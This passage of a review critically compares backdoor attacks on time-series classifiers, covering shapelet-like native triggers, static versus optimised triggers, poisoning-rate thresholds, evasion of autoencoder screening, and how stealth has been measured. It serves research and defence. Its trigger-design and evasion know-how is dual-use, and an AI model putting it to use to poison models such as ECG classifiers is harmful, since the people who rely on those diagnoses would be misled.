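Briston and colleagues claim their attack is stealthy, but they neither measure the distance between the original and altered signals nor compare the attack with any other. Measuring that distance matters more here than for a bounded additive trigger, because a diffusion model can rewrite the entire signal. If it turned a recording of walking into a convincing recording of running, a classifier that labelled the result "running" would be correct. They also found that the backdoor became more effective when text guided fewer of the steps and more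 noise remained in the data. The classifier may therefore have learned to respond partly to the leftover noise rather than to the meaning of the text.

A trigger can also borrow its shape from real data without any generator network. *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026) does this for classifiers that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. The method collects the same short window from all training signals of the target class. It takes the median at each position and the direction in which the windows vary most, then mixes the two and scales the result to a chosen energy:

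$$t=\alpha\,\frac{\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)p}{\lVert\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)p\rVert_2}$$

Here μ is the median window, p the direction of greatest variation, λ the mixing weight and α the trigger's size. With λ = 1, the trigger is a scaled copy of a typical window from the target class. The formula does not use the signal that will carry the trigger, so the trigger may clash with the signal around it even if its shape is typical of the target class.

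## Can a trigger be a local pattern that looks native to the data?

The triggers described so far are meant to go unnoticed because they are small. A visible trigger could also avoid suspicion if it looked like something that normally occurs in the data, such as an early heartbeat in an electrocardiogram or a kettle switching on in a record of household power use. In research on time-series classification, short patterns that help identify a class are called shapelets.

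### Shapelets and how to find them

*Time Series Shapelets* (Ye and Keogh, 2009) introduced the idea with leaves of the stinging nettle and the false nettle, whose outlines were converted into series. The outlines are very similar overall, and insect bites add noise, so comparing whole series did little better than guessing. But the stinging nettle's stem meets the leaf at almost 90 degrees and the false nettle's at a much shallower angle, so the short stretch of the series around the stem separates the two species.

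To check whether a series contains a shapelet, one slides the shapelet along it and keeps the best match. aeon's *Shapelet based time series machine learning*, a tutorial for a software library, gives the usual distance. For a shapelet S of length l and a series x of length T, it is

$$\operatorname{dist}(S,x)=\min_{1\le i\le T-l+1}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{l}(s_j-x_{i+j-1})^2}$$

Take the shapelet (0, 2, 0) and the series (0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0.5, 0). There are five possible alignments.

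| Starting step | Values in the series | Sum of squared differences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2 | 8 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 0, 2, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 6.25 | 2.50 |

The distance is therefore 0.5, from the alignment that starts at step 4. Most of aeon's shapelet methods first rescale the shapelet and each window to zero mean and unit variance. The small bump at the start, (0, 1, 0), then matches the shapelet exactly, so the distance falls to 0.

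Ye and Keogh's basic search treats every subsequence of every training series as a candidate. It computes the candidate's distance to each series, sorts the series by distance and looks for the threshold that best separates the classes. The measure of separation is information gain, the drop in entropy when the threshold splits the dataset D into D₁ and D₂:

$$\text{Gain}=I(D)-\frac{|D_1|}{|D|}I(D_1)-\frac{|D_2|}{|D|}I(D_2),\qquad I=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

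where p_c is the share of class c. In one of their examples, six series belong to class A and four to class B. The five series nearest to the candidate are all from A, which leaves one A and four Bs on the far side of the threshold. Entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.250, a gain of 0.423. The search is slow, because a dataset of 200 series with 275 time steps each has almost 7.5 million candidates. Ye and Keogh made it about a thousand times faster on a dataset of lightning recordings by abandoning hopeless candidates early. Some later methods sample candidates at random, and others generate shapelets by gradient descent, so that the pattern need not occur in any training series.

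The classifier is a decision tree that compares distances with thresholds. It labels a plant leaf "false nettle" if the leaf's series has a subsequence within a distance of 5.1 of the shapelet, whatever the rest of the leaf looks like. On a dataset of an actor's hand movements with and without a gun, a classifier with one shapelet reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the nearest-neighbour method. That shapelet was a small dip that occurs when the empty hand drops to the actor's side and overshoots.

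Neural networks don't store shapelets explicitly, but a convolutional filter that slides along a series and passes on its strongest response works much like one. *ShapeX*, a method for explaining time-series classifiers, assumes that key shapelets drive most of the classifiers' decisions, but some networks may rely more on a signal's overall level or rhythm.

### The case for a native pattern

A shapelet tree behaves much like a successfully backdoored model, since one short pattern determines the label regardless of the rest of the series. An architecture that is good at finding such patterns should also be good at learning a trigger. A trigger of 15 time steps, for example, leaves 89% of an ECG5000 heartbeat unchanged.

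A native-looking pattern can also be large, so the network doesn't have to learn to react to tiny changes. An early heartbeat of full height would far exceed a 10% amplitude bound and have a large RMS, yet a cardiologist might see nothing unusual in it. Measures of size are therefore of little use for judging this kind of stealth.

However, the pattern also has to fit the signal around it. A pause usually follows a premature heartbeat, so a copied beat without that pause would look wrong to a specialist even if its shape were perfect.

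### Accidental activation

A trigger pattern that looks natural because it occurs in real signals will sometimes appear in clean data and activate the backdoor even when no attacker has inserted it.

Suppose that a backdoored classifier would label 90% of 1,000 clean test series correctly if none contained the trigger pattern, and that a fifth of the series belong to the target class. The pattern occurs naturally in 5% of the series in every class, so 40 series from other classes and ten from the target class contain it. The classifier gives all 50 the target label. Without the pattern, it would have labelled 36 of the 40 correctly and mislabelled one of the ten, so it loses 36 correct labels and gains one. Clean accuracy falls from 90% to 86.5%.

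More generally, let a be the share of clean series that contain the pattern, h the probability that the pattern activates the backdoor, A the accuracy without it and p the target class's share. If the pattern is equally common in all classes, then

$$\text{loss of clean accuracy}=a\,h\,(A-p)$$

Such a loss can be hard to recognise. In this example, accidental activation in 3.5% of series would reduce clean accuracy as much as TSBA does on univariate data when the attacker trains the model. A defender would learn more by checking which labels the model wrongly predicts, because accidental activation only causes errors towards the target label.

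A longer series is more likely to contain an accidental match. If each alignment matches with probability q, independently of the others, at least one of n alignments matches with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.04% and a pattern of 15 steps, this is about 5% for an ECG5000 heartbeat, which has 126 alignments, and 35% for a Haptics series, which has 1,078. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the true figures would be lower. A classifier that responds to the pattern at only one position has far fewer accidental matches, but a network that pools its responses over time may not learn to do this.

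Natural occurrences of the pattern also interfere with learning the backdoor. In the 5% example, suppose the attacker adds triggered copies of 10% of 1,000 training series, drawn evenly from all classes. Among series from non-target classes, 80 then contain the pattern with the target label, and 40 contain it naturally with their true label. If inserted and natural patterns are indistinguishable, the best prediction for such a series gives the target label a probability of two thirds. The backdoor works, but it also fires on series that contain the pattern naturally. With copies of only 1%, just eight of 48 carry the target label, so the true label is more likely. The poisoning rate therefore has to exceed the pattern's natural rate for the backdoor to work.

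*SoK* (2024), a study of security risks in healthcare AI, reports a result that resembles this threshold. The study added a short cosine wave to electrocardiograms to make a convolutional network classify them as atrial fibrillation. With a wave 2% as long as the recording, the backdoor never worked at a poisoning rate of 1% but worked on 97.67% of inputs at 5%. But a regular cosine wave of fixed amplitude is uncommon in electrocardiograms, so the backdoor more likely failed at 1% because there were too few poisoned examples than because natural occurrences of the pattern competed with them.

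### Conflict with the true class

The most obvious native pattern to use as a trigger is a shapelet of the target class, but it may work without a backdoor. If someone inserts the false nettle's shapelet into a nettle's series, Ye and Keogh's tree, which was trained on clean data, will classify the series as false nettle. A high ASR would therefore show little about the effect of poisoning. The attacker's label might even be correct. If doctors diagnose a disorder from a particular wave, a recording that contains this wave shows a genuine sign of the disorder.

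Running the trigger on a clean model shows whether it produces the target label without any poisoning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) includes this check for spiking neural networks, which process events in time, using triggers that rearrange the timing of those events. A clean model gave the target label to at most 1.18% of triggered inputs from other classes. After poisoning, the three triggers reached ASRs of 100%, 69% and 22%, so nearly all of the response came from the backdoor. A shapelet taken from the target class could easily fail this check, because a clean model may already associate it with that class.

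A shapelet of some other class creates the opposite problem. Nearly all clean series of that class contain the pattern and are labeled accordingly, so either the backdoor fails on that class or the model loses most of its accuracy on it. With five classes of equal size and an accuracy of 90%, overall accuracy could fall by as much as 18 points.

The remaining candidates are patterns that occur in every class and don't help predict the label. They avoid the conflict, but the more common such a pattern is, the more often it activates the backdoor by accident. A plausible-looking pattern that never occurs in clean recordings would be better for the attacker, although an expert who knows the recordings well might find it odd.

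### Jumps at the edges

A segment can look natural by itself and still not fit where someone inserts it. In the autoregressive signal used earlier, with a coefficient of 0.95 and unit variance, the step between neighbouring values has a standard deviation of 0.32. If a segment from one recording overwrites part of another, the values on either side of the join are independent, so their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, about 4.5 times as large. About half of these jumps exceed three standard deviations of an ordinary step, compared with only 0.3% of ordinary steps.

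BackTime, the forecasting attack, starts its trigger from the last clean value, which limits the jump at the start of the trigger but not at the end, where the true signal resumes. Adding a pattern to the signal avoids both jumps if the pattern begins and ends at zero, but the sum may no longer look native. For example, adding one heartbeat on top of another produces a single oversized beat. A cosine starts at its highest value, so the cosine wave in *SoK* began with a jump of its full amplitude unless it was shifted or tapered.

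### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to have tested a shapelet as the trigger for a backdoored time-series classifier. The overview in *TimeGuard* doesn't mention one, and Xiang and colleagues don't describe any of the seven classification attacks in their comparison as using shapelets.

The oldest of those seven, *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020), used a local trigger on electrocardiograms. It attacked transfer learning, in which a developer takes a published "teacher" model and retrains part of it as a "student". The attacker alters the teacher, and students that keep the altered layers inherit the backdoor.

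Later papers call the attack BackTransfer. Xiang and colleagues and *Mind the Intention* (2026) both describe its triggers as triangular waveforms. Wang and colleagues themselves write only of a time segment that can be a "wave-like wavelet", and the triangular description may come from their plots. A triangle might pass for the tallest wave of a heartbeat, which is roughly triangular, but Wang and colleagues neither argue this nor test it.

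The shape comes from an optimisation. Wang and colleagues first select internal neurons that pruning and retraining would probably leave alone. They then choose a segment, such as the first window of the signal, fill it with random values and adjust these by gradient descent to minimise

$$0.7\sum_j (v_j-f_j)^2+0.3\,\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \mathrm{AE}(x_i)-x_i\rVert^2$$

Here f_j is the activation of neuron j, v_j is its target value, and AE is an autoencoder trained on clean data, which reconstructs similar inputs well and dissimilar ones badly. The second term therefore favours triggers that leave the input looking like ordinary data. However, it measures realism imperfectly, because an autoencoder can also reconstruct some shapes that were not in its training data.

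Wang and colleagues used data from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database and aimed to make abnormal beats appear normal. In one version, the network received a picture of the plotted curve. In the other, which is closer to a time series, they cut the signal into beats and rearranged each beat's values into a square image. This second version of the attack succeeded on 91.3% of triggered inputs from the original dataset and 98.4% of those from an external one. Clean accuracy was 90.8%, about 1.5% lower than before.

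Only this second version shows what the autoencoder term contributes. When the defender screened inputs with an autoencoder, adding the term raised the attack's success rate on the original dataset from 45.4% to 93.3%. This supports the idea that realism helps a trigger get past a reconstruction check, at least in pictures of electrocardiograms. Wang and colleagues do not report a count of accidental activations or a test with cardiologists.

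Experiments on other tasks address parts of this question. The radio attack described earlier uses typical windows from the target class, so it is the attack most similar to a shapelet trigger and has the same risk that the window already indicates that class. In forecasting, Xiang and colleagues start with real segments that preceded data resembling the target pattern. They then optimise these segments, so the final trigger may no longer look like its source.

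Models don't learn every local shape equally well. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition whose organisers planted 45 triggers, each 75 samples long on three channels, by retraining a clean model on a thirtieth of the original data. They discarded some other shapes that the model reacted to too weakly or not at all. With brain recordings, *Active Poisoning* (2024) found that sine waves, sawtooth waves and random pulses all worked, generally better than the study's standard pulse trigger. But its sine and sawtooth waves repeat every second, so they give the network many more chances to respond than a single local event would.

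### What SFAttack adds

Gu and colleagues' SFAttack is the clearest use of shapelets in an attack on time-series classifiers, but it produces adversarial examples, not backdoors. The attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class.

For each class, the method finds the shapelet with the highest information gain. It then splits the gradient of the loss into the part on the shapelet, ∇L(s), and the part on the rest of the series, ∇L(x̂), and moves the series in the direction

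$$p=\frac{\nabla L(s)}{\lVert\nabla L(s)\rVert_2}+0.1\,\frac{\nabla L(\hat x)}{\lVert\nabla L(\hat x)\rVert_2}$$

About 99% of this step's energy falls on the shapelet. The method then splits the step into waves with a discrete cosine transform, removes the low-frequency ones, and rescales the rest. It repeats the procedure ten times. The loss steers each series towards the class of the most similar series with a different label, which should be the easiest class to confuse it with.

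The shapelets cover half of each series, so they are local only in a loose sense. Gu and colleagues report a perturbation about 17.4% smaller in l₂ norm than those of the baselines, at a comparable success rate. Compared with the smallest baseline perturbation for each of their nine dataset-classifier pairs, the reduction ranges from about 6% to 23%. The norms they list range from 4.6 to 24, far above the stated budget of 0.25, so they are presumably on a different scale and only their ratios are informative.

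Some of the reduction comes from the location. On the ECG dataset with InceptionTime, random segments of the same length needed a norm of 15.28, against 13.25 for shapelets, with similar success rates (81.9% and 82.6%). This comparison may understate the effect, because two randomly placed segments that each cover half of a series share about two thirds of their length on average. It also covers only one dataset and one model. To first order, the most that a change of fixed size within a segment can raise the loss is proportional to the gradient's norm there. A shapelet is therefore a better location only if the network is more sensitive to changes there, but the shapelet search uses only the data and does not measure that sensitivity.

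This result is useful for backdoors because it shows that changes of equal size can have different effects depending on where they fall in the signal. A trigger that covers the evidence for the true class could also make the attacker's label easier to learn, because less of the signal would indicate the true class. But a specialist is likely to look at that part of the signal. The success rates and the 17.4% don't carry over to backdoors, because poisoning teaches the model to respond to the trigger, and a region that had little influence on a clean model may have a great deal on a backdoored one.

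SFAttack also gives no evidence about native-looking triggers, because it adds a rapid oscillation on top of a shapelet rather than inserting a shapelet as the trigger. Its filter removes low frequencies, so it would remove almost all of a native-looking trigger such as a smooth bump 15 steps wide.

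## How do the designs compare when tested side by side?

ASRs from different studies are hard to compare because the datasets, networks, poisoning rates and target labels differ. Jiang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues each tested several kinds of trigger using a single training procedure. All three tests included simple static triggers, but their results for these triggers conflict.

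### Three simple triggers and TSBA

Jiang and colleagues had little earlier work to compare TSBA against, so they made three static triggers. The start pattern alternates between the series' highest and lowest values over about the first 5% of time steps. The peak pattern puts the same extreme values over peaks or troughs. The powerline hum runs through the whole series in every channel, with an amplitude of 10% of the range. As with TSBA, Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training series with each trigger, and they used the same 13 datasets and three networks. The table summarises the 39 results for each attack in per cent, except for the last column, which is in percentage points.

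| Trigger | Range of ASR | Average ASR | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start pattern | 42.5–62.4 | 52.2 | 6.0 |
| Peak pattern | 44.2–62.0 | 53.9 | 8.5 |
| Powerline hum | 64.3–80.6 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| TSBA, attacker trains | 94.5–100 | 99.1 | 2.4 |
| TSBA, victim retrains | 69.4–94.0 | 81.6 | 4.9 |

The attacker trains the classifiers for the simple triggers, so the fair comparison is with TSBA's 99.1%. Even when the victim retrains, TSBA beats the hum by an average of just under eight points. Jiang and colleagues say it wins every one of these experiments, but on KickvsPunch the hum does slightly better with two of the three networks (75.9% against 75.8%, and 76.0% against 75.4%).

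They conclude that an effective trigger should change the entire signal smoothly, and that the signal's own peaks may mask short, steep jumps. Their results support changing the entire signal more than they support smoothness, since they say that the hum gives the signal a suspicious sawtooth look. The hum's advantage doesn't seem to come from its size. The start pattern alternates between the two extremes over 5% of the time steps, which changes those values by about half the range or more. That gives it an RMS of roughly 11% of the range, and Jiang and colleagues put the hum's at 10%. The clearest remaining difference is that the hum reaches every time step.

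They also doubled each trigger on one BirdChicken series to see which parts of the series the classifier relied on. The start pattern grew to 10% of the time steps, the hum to 20% of the range, and TSBA's bound to 20%. Only TSBA's triggers changed the label, at both normal and doubled size. But the normal hum works on 72 to 80% of BirdChicken inputs, so this series is not typical.

### Five networks and eight datasets

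Huang and colleagues gave every attack three rounds of training and a 50% poisoning rate. Their static trigger is the 15-step segment of random noise described earlier, which differs for each target label.

FreqBack, their own attack, optimises a separate trigger for each series and steers its spectrum towards the frequencies that most affect the model.

The table shows ASR followed by clean accuracy on three of the datasets, in per cent and averaged over the five networks.

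| | ElectricDevices | Epilepsy | UWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a backdoor | 68.7 | 94.9 | 78.6 |
| Static, random labels | 86.4 / 64.6 | 63.3 / 80.7 | 44.8 / 60.5 |
| PGD, random labels | 74.2 / 64.6 | 79.6 / 89.1 | 62.0 / 66.1 |
| TSBA, random labels | 14.4 / 65.9 | 22.9 / 77.5 | 11.8 / 65.0 |
| FreqBack, random labels | 98.6 / 66.9 | 94.2 / 93.5 | 91.1 / 79.5 |
| TSBA, single label | 98.6 / 61.1 | 92.9 / 80.4 | 99.0 / 73.6 |
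| FreqBack, single label | 99.3 / 68.5 | 99.5 / 94.2 | 97.1 / 77.5 |

With random labels, FreqBack has the highest average ASR among the attacks that Huang and colleagues ran on all eight datasets. TSBA has the lowest ASR on every dataset, but we can infer almost nothing about its triggers from this.

TSBA's generator receives only the recording, so the triggered series contains no information about which label the experimenter drew. If the experimenter drew "circle" for one recording of a gesture and "square" for an identical one, the generator would make the same trigger for both, and no classifier could give each its drawn label. With K classes, the experimenter draws from K − 1 wrong labels, so even a classifier that always avoided the true class would match the drawn label only 1/(K − 1) of the time.

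That ceiling is 14.3% for UWave's eight classes, where TSBA averages 11.8%, and 16.7% for ElectricDevices, where TSBA averages 14.4%. TSBA's average is below the ceiling on the other six datasets too. Huang and colleagues also attribute TSBA's low averages to the generator's limited knowledge of the target label. PGD and FreqBack don't have this problem because the drawn label is part of the loss they minimise for each series.

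The single-label results are therefore the meaningful ones for TSBA. Its ASR averages 95.6% over all eight datasets, against 99.3% for FreqBack. On ElectricDevices and UWave, its ASRs are within about a percentage point of the 99.7% and 97.8% that Jiang and colleagues measured when the attacker trains the model, so a second group has roughly reproduced that part of their work.

TSBA is further behind FreqBack on clean accuracy, losing 5.6 points on average compared with 0.5. Most of the loss comes from the plain convolutional network, which drops by about 15 points, compared with about three for the other four networks. On ElectricDevices, the convolutional network's accuracy falls from 60.5% to 29.2%. A user who tested this model on ordinary signals would probably reject it.

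A static trigger of plain random noise beats FGSM, which computes a trigger for each series, on five of the eight datasets. But its success rate depends heavily on the network. On ElectricDevices, it reaches about 98% with four networks and 39.0% with DynamicConv. On UWave, it reaches 98.9% with the plain convolutional network, more than FreqBack's 94.3%, but only 15.9% with the LSTM. The convolutional network's clean accuracy there is also lower with the static trigger, at 58.0% compared with 77.3% under FreqBack.

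### TimeTrojan and the cost of a search

Huang and colleagues tested TimeTrojan on only three small datasets, with random labels, because its evolutionary search is slow. Its ASR averaged 100% on Climate, 89.5% on Epilepsy and 95.7% on RacketSports, compared with 96.3%, 94.2% and 93.1% for FreqBack. TimeTrojan's clean accuracy was lower than FreqBack's on all three.

The gap between TimeTrojan and FreqBack on Epilepsy comes from one network, the plain convolutional network, where TimeTrojan's attack success rate (ASR) was only 56.4%. Across the other four networks, TimeTrojan averaged 97.8% and FreqBack averaged 96.8%. Neither attack is clearly better on ASR alone.

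Making triggers for UWave's 352 training series with a bidirectional recurrent network took 28 seconds with TSBA, 19 seconds with FreqBack and 123,028 seconds, or about 34 hours, with TimeTrojan. Part of the gap comes from TimeTrojan's implementation, which handled one series at a time because the processor was the bottleneck. Running many searches in parallel would narrow the gap.

TSBA takes only one to 16 seconds longer than FreqBack on the three datasets that Huang and colleagues timed, even though generators require a lot of computation. FreqBack has to run a new search for every new signal, but this usually takes less than 0.1 seconds.

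### Why are simple triggers often weak?

Time series have fewer input dimensions and degrees of freedom than images, and Jiang and colleagues think this makes fixed patterns less effective. Huang and colleagues argue that a trigger fails when its energy lies at frequencies to which the model is insensitive. They find that recurrent networks react mainly to low frequencies, while convolutional networks and DynamicConv react mainly to middle and high ones.

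A lack of dimensions does not seem to be the main reason static triggers do poorly. The static trigger has its highest average, 86.4%, on ElectricDevices, which has the fewest values per series of the eight datasets (96). Its lowest average, 44.8%, is on UWave, which has 945 values per series.

Jiang and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. A KickvsPunch recording has 62 channels and at least 274 time steps, or about 17,000 values, more than five times as many as a 32 by 32 colour image. The start pattern averages 54% on KickvsPunch and 50% on BirdChicken, whose series have 512 values.

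The two studies also overlap on ElectricDevices, where the number of values is the same by definition. Jiang and colleagues' start pattern reached an ASR of 47.1% with a TCN and 46.5% with an LSTM, while Huang and colleagues' noise segment reached 98.5% with both. The noise segment had the supposedly harder task, with random labels, but it covered 15 time steps instead of about five and appeared in half of the training data instead of roughly a tenth. One or more of these differences, or the shape of the pattern, more than doubled the ASR.

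Jiang and colleagues may still be right about hidden triggers. A segment of loud noise is easy to see, so its success doesn't show that a trigger can be both faint and effective in 96 values. But its success does rule out the small number of dimensions as the reason a conspicuous trigger fails.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the frequency mismatch with the bidirectional recurrent network on RacketSports. The network is most sensitive to low frequencies, but the static and PGD triggers have more energy in the middle range, and TSBA's triggers have more in the middle and high ranges. The researchers call this mismatch the root cause of the attacks' poor performance.

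In this example, though, two of the three attacks perform well. PGD reaches 93.4%, its best result with any network on RacketSports, and the static trigger reaches 85.3%. TSBA reaches 91.1% with a single label but only 21.3% with random labels, because of the missing label.

The ElectricDevices results don't fit the theory any better. Both recurrent networks learn the static noise almost perfectly, while DynamicConv, which should be more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, mostly fails to learn it. Short segments of random noise contain energy at all frequencies on average, so they should include the frequencies a network is sensitive to. That sensitivity can also change during the attack, because poisoning trains the model to react to the trigger.

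In the most direct test, Huang and colleagues removed the term that draws FreqBack's trigger towards the sensitive frequencies. They also tried triggers with only low or only high frequencies. The table gives the average ASR over five networks for the version without that term, followed by the change in percentage points for the others.

| Dataset | No guidance | Sensitive frequencies | Low only | High only |
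|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 94.5 | +1.0 | +0.4 | −4.0 |
| Climate | 95.0 | +1.3 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Stock | 100.0 | −1.8 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Epilepsy | 94.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −2.9 |
| RacketSports | 93.8 | −0.7 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| UWave | 88.2 | +2.9 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| Eye | 97.0 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +2.0 |

Guidance raises the ASR by 0.6 points on average and clean accuracy by 0.9. The guided version has the best ASR on three of the seven datasets. FreqBack without guidance still averages 94.7%, compared with 82.9% for PGD on the same datasets, so guidance explains very little of FreqBack's lead over PGD. One possible cause is PGD's amplitude bound, which stops it from changing any value by more than 0.3, whereas FreqBack only penalises the trigger's overall energy. But in the example from Eye that Huang and colleagues plot, FreqBack changes fewer positions and by smaller amounts, so larger changes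 may not be the reason.

Frequency could still matter for particular networks despite the ablation result. If Huang and colleagues are right, low frequencies should help with recurrent networks and high frequencies with convolutional networks, and averaging over all five networks could hide both effects.

A shortage of training examples might explain more than either theory. With random labels and a 50% poisoning rate, each of the seven noise segments appears in about 1,275 training series on ElectricDevices, while each of the eight on UWave appears in about 44.

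With so few examples, a network can memorise the poisoned series instead of learning the segment. The static trigger's ASR falls from 79.0% on the training set to 63.3% on the test set for Epilepsy, and from 90.9% to 71.5% for RacketSports. The noise is identical in both sets, so if the network had learned to recognise it, the ASR should be about the same on each. FreqBack's ASR falls by only about three points. The number of examples can't fully explain the static trigger's results, because each segment appears about 400 times in Synthetic and 107 times in Climate, yet the ASR is 71.0% on Synthetic and 85.3% on Climate.

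### Five triggers without the training data

Dong and colleagues tested Jiang and colleagues' simple triggers in a harder situation, where the attacker has a trained model but none of its training data. Dong and colleagues' method, TrojanTime, alters series from an unrelated dataset until the model assigns them to each of its classes. It then trains the model on these series with and without the trigger.

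Two measures are meant to protect clean accuracy. One penalises any difference between the new and original models' raw class scores (logits) on the altered series without the trigger. The other freezes the batch normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network using averages from the original training data.

Dong and colleagues ran experiments on eight UCR datasets with four networks: InceptionTime, LSTMFCN, MACNN and a TCN. They used the start and peak patterns (which they call "fixed" and "random") and hums with wavelengths of 5, 10 and 20 time steps. The original models averaged 81.8% accuracy.

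The averages here overstate how well the triggers work, because they include models that give every input the target label. Such failures are particularly hard to notice on Earthquakes. Its test set has 139 series, and the ASRs match fractions of 35, which implies that the other 104 series are in the target class. A model that always predicted that class would have a clean accuracy of 74.8%, slightly above the original accuracy of three of the four networks. Thirteen of the 20 results on Earthquakes show exactly this accuracy and an ASR of 100%.

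The last column of the table therefore leaves out Earthquakes. It shows how many of each trigger's 28 remaining results have an ASR of at least 90% and a clean accuracy no more than five points below the original model's.

| Trigger | Average clean accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) | Results with high ASR and little damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hum, 5 steps | 67.1 | 67.3 | 3 |
| Hum, 10 steps | 63.5 | 66.9 | 2 |
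| Hum, 20 steps | 63.8 | 66.0 | 1 |
| Start pattern | 73.9 | 86.3 | 10 |
| Peak pattern | 67.0 | 90.3 | 6 |

The peak pattern has the highest average ASR, but the start pattern more often succeeds without ruining the model. Even the start pattern does so in only 10 of 28 cases, which is hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' statement that the model keeps its accuracy and has a high ASR in most cases. Both patterns do better than any hum, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found.

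They explain the ranking by frequency. They argue that replacing part of a series visibly alters its spectrum, while adding a hum without careful design does not. They support this by noting that the fastest hum has the highest average ASR of the three. But the three averages are within 1.3 points of each other, and two apparently identical experiments in the same paper differ by far more. With the start pattern on ECG5000, LSTMFCN has an ASR of 72.1% in the main results and 99.9% in the ablation study.

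The missing training data may explain the reversal better. A pattern that overwrites part of a series looks much the same whatever values it replaces, so a model can learn it on one dataset and recognise it on another. A hum mixes with the signal, and a model that learned to pick it out from unrelated series may not recognise it when it is added to a heartbeat signal. Jiang and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of signal, so their hum did not have to transfer to a different kind.

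The training procedure can also matter more than the trigger. When Dong and colleagues let the batch normalisation layers change, the start pattern's ASR on ECG5000 fell from 100% to 19.6% with InceptionTime and from 99.9% to 7.0% with LSTMFCN, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same. These drops are much larger than any difference between the average ASRs of their five triggers.

A cleaner comparison would change only the trigger. *TimeGuard* does this to test defences in forecasting. It compares a fixed random trigger, a single learned trigger based on FreqBack's objective, and BackTime's generated triggers. By default, the attacks poison 3% of the time stamps and 30% of the variables.

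### Does the backdoor do the work?

A trigger that an attacker optimises against the finished model may work as an adversarial example, like those of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, even without the backdoor.

The five-point classifier from the FGSM example shows how easily this can happen. With a bound of 0.1, the trigger raised the score from −1.72 to −1.14, and the classifier still predicted "other". With a bound of 0.3, the value Huang and colleagues use for FGSM and PGD, the score rises by 0.3 × 5.8 = 1.74, to 0.02. The classifier now predicts "target", even though its weights have not changed. An experimenter who had also poisoned the classifier would record this as a successful backdoor.

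Running the same procedure against a clean copy of the network, the control suggested earlier, gives a measure of the backdoor's contribution:

$$\text{contribution of the backdoor}=\text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}$$

An attack success rate (ASR) of 95% on the backdoored model would be little evidence that poisoning helped if the ASR on a clean model were 90%, but strong evidence if it were 10%. For attacks that optimise each trigger, the search has to be rerun against the clean model, because reusing triggers made for the backdoored model would understate what an attacker could do without poisoning.

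None of the three comparisons appears to include this control. The omission matters most for PGD and FreqBack, which search for a new trigger for each test series using a loss that includes the target label. TimeTrojan also tunes its triggers against the model, so the 100% ASR that Ding and colleagues report in most cases needs the same check. TSBA trains its generator against the same classifier it later attacks, unless the victim retrains the model.

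Chathoth and Lee report success rates only against unmodified classifiers, ranging from 91 to 98%. In a 2023 study of adversarial examples, Ding and colleagues' best method, which could only query the model, fooled an LSTM on UWave 27.3% of the time, up from 19.3%. On the same dataset, FreqBack reaches 73.9% with a backdoored LSTM and PGD 21.6%. An attacker who knows the weights should do better than one who can only query the model, so we can't tell from these figures how much of FreqBack's ASR comes from the backdoor.

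Static triggers give the clearest evidence that the networks learned something from the poisoned data. The random noise is not optimised against the model, and a clean model would not be expected to associate the seven segments with their assigned labels. On ElectricDevices, four of the five networks still output the matching label about 98% of the time.

All three groups already had clean models, whose accuracy they report, so they could have run the clean-model check from *Temporal Poisoning*, the study of spiking networks, without training new ones.

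## How has the stealth of a trigger been measured?

Even when a backdoor works, anyone who looks at the incoming signals might notice the trigger. Papers often use "stealthy" for both the backdoor and the trigger. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025), a paper about backdoors in models of tabular data such as patient records, distinguishes imperceptibility from stealth. It calls a trigger imperceptible if a human observer or a simple statistical check would miss it in the input. It uses stealth more broadly, to include the training process and the model's internals. An attack with an obvious trigger can therefore still be stealthy if it gets past every defence.

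Jiang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues support their claims of stealth with five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it depends on | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Difference between the clean and triggered signals | RMS on 13 datasets | No figures in the main text |
| Plots of signals | The same difference, drawn at one scale | Examples from three datasets | Examples from Eye |
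| Spectrum | Frequencies in the signal or the trigger | Clean and triggered signals | Triggers, next to the model's sensitivity |
| Attention map | Time steps that influence the model's output | One BirdChicken series | Examples from Eye |
| Clean accuracy | Labels for signals without a trigger | All attack experiments | All attack experiments |

### Clean accuracy and the hidden backdoor

Huang and colleagues write that higher clean accuracy indicates a stealthy backdoor. This is reasonable for the backdoor, because a user who tests the model on ordinary signals will find nothing wrong. But those signals contain no trigger, so clean accuracy doesn't measure whether the trigger is visible.

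In their own results on Eye with a TCN, the static trigger, a burst of random noise, gives a clean accuracy of 96.3% and an ASR of 100%, while FreqBack gives 90.0% and 96.3%. Judged by clean accuracy, the burst of noise would be the stealthier of the two. The gap of six percentage points, or five of the 80 test series, is too small to rank the attacks, but the results do show that a conspicuous trigger doesn't necessarily reduce clean accuracy.

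An attack with small triggers can also ruin clean accuracy, as TSBA did with the plain convolutional network on ElectricDevices.

### The size of TSBA's triggers

Of the two papers, only the one by Jiang and colleagues reports systematic measurements of trigger size in its main text. They ran the trained generators on every series in all 13 datasets and expressed each trigger's RMS as a share of the series' magnitude. The average was 2.1%, well below the 10% cap. For a sine wave, a trigger of average size gives an SNR of about 24.5 dB, compared with 11 dB for one that stays at the cap throughout.

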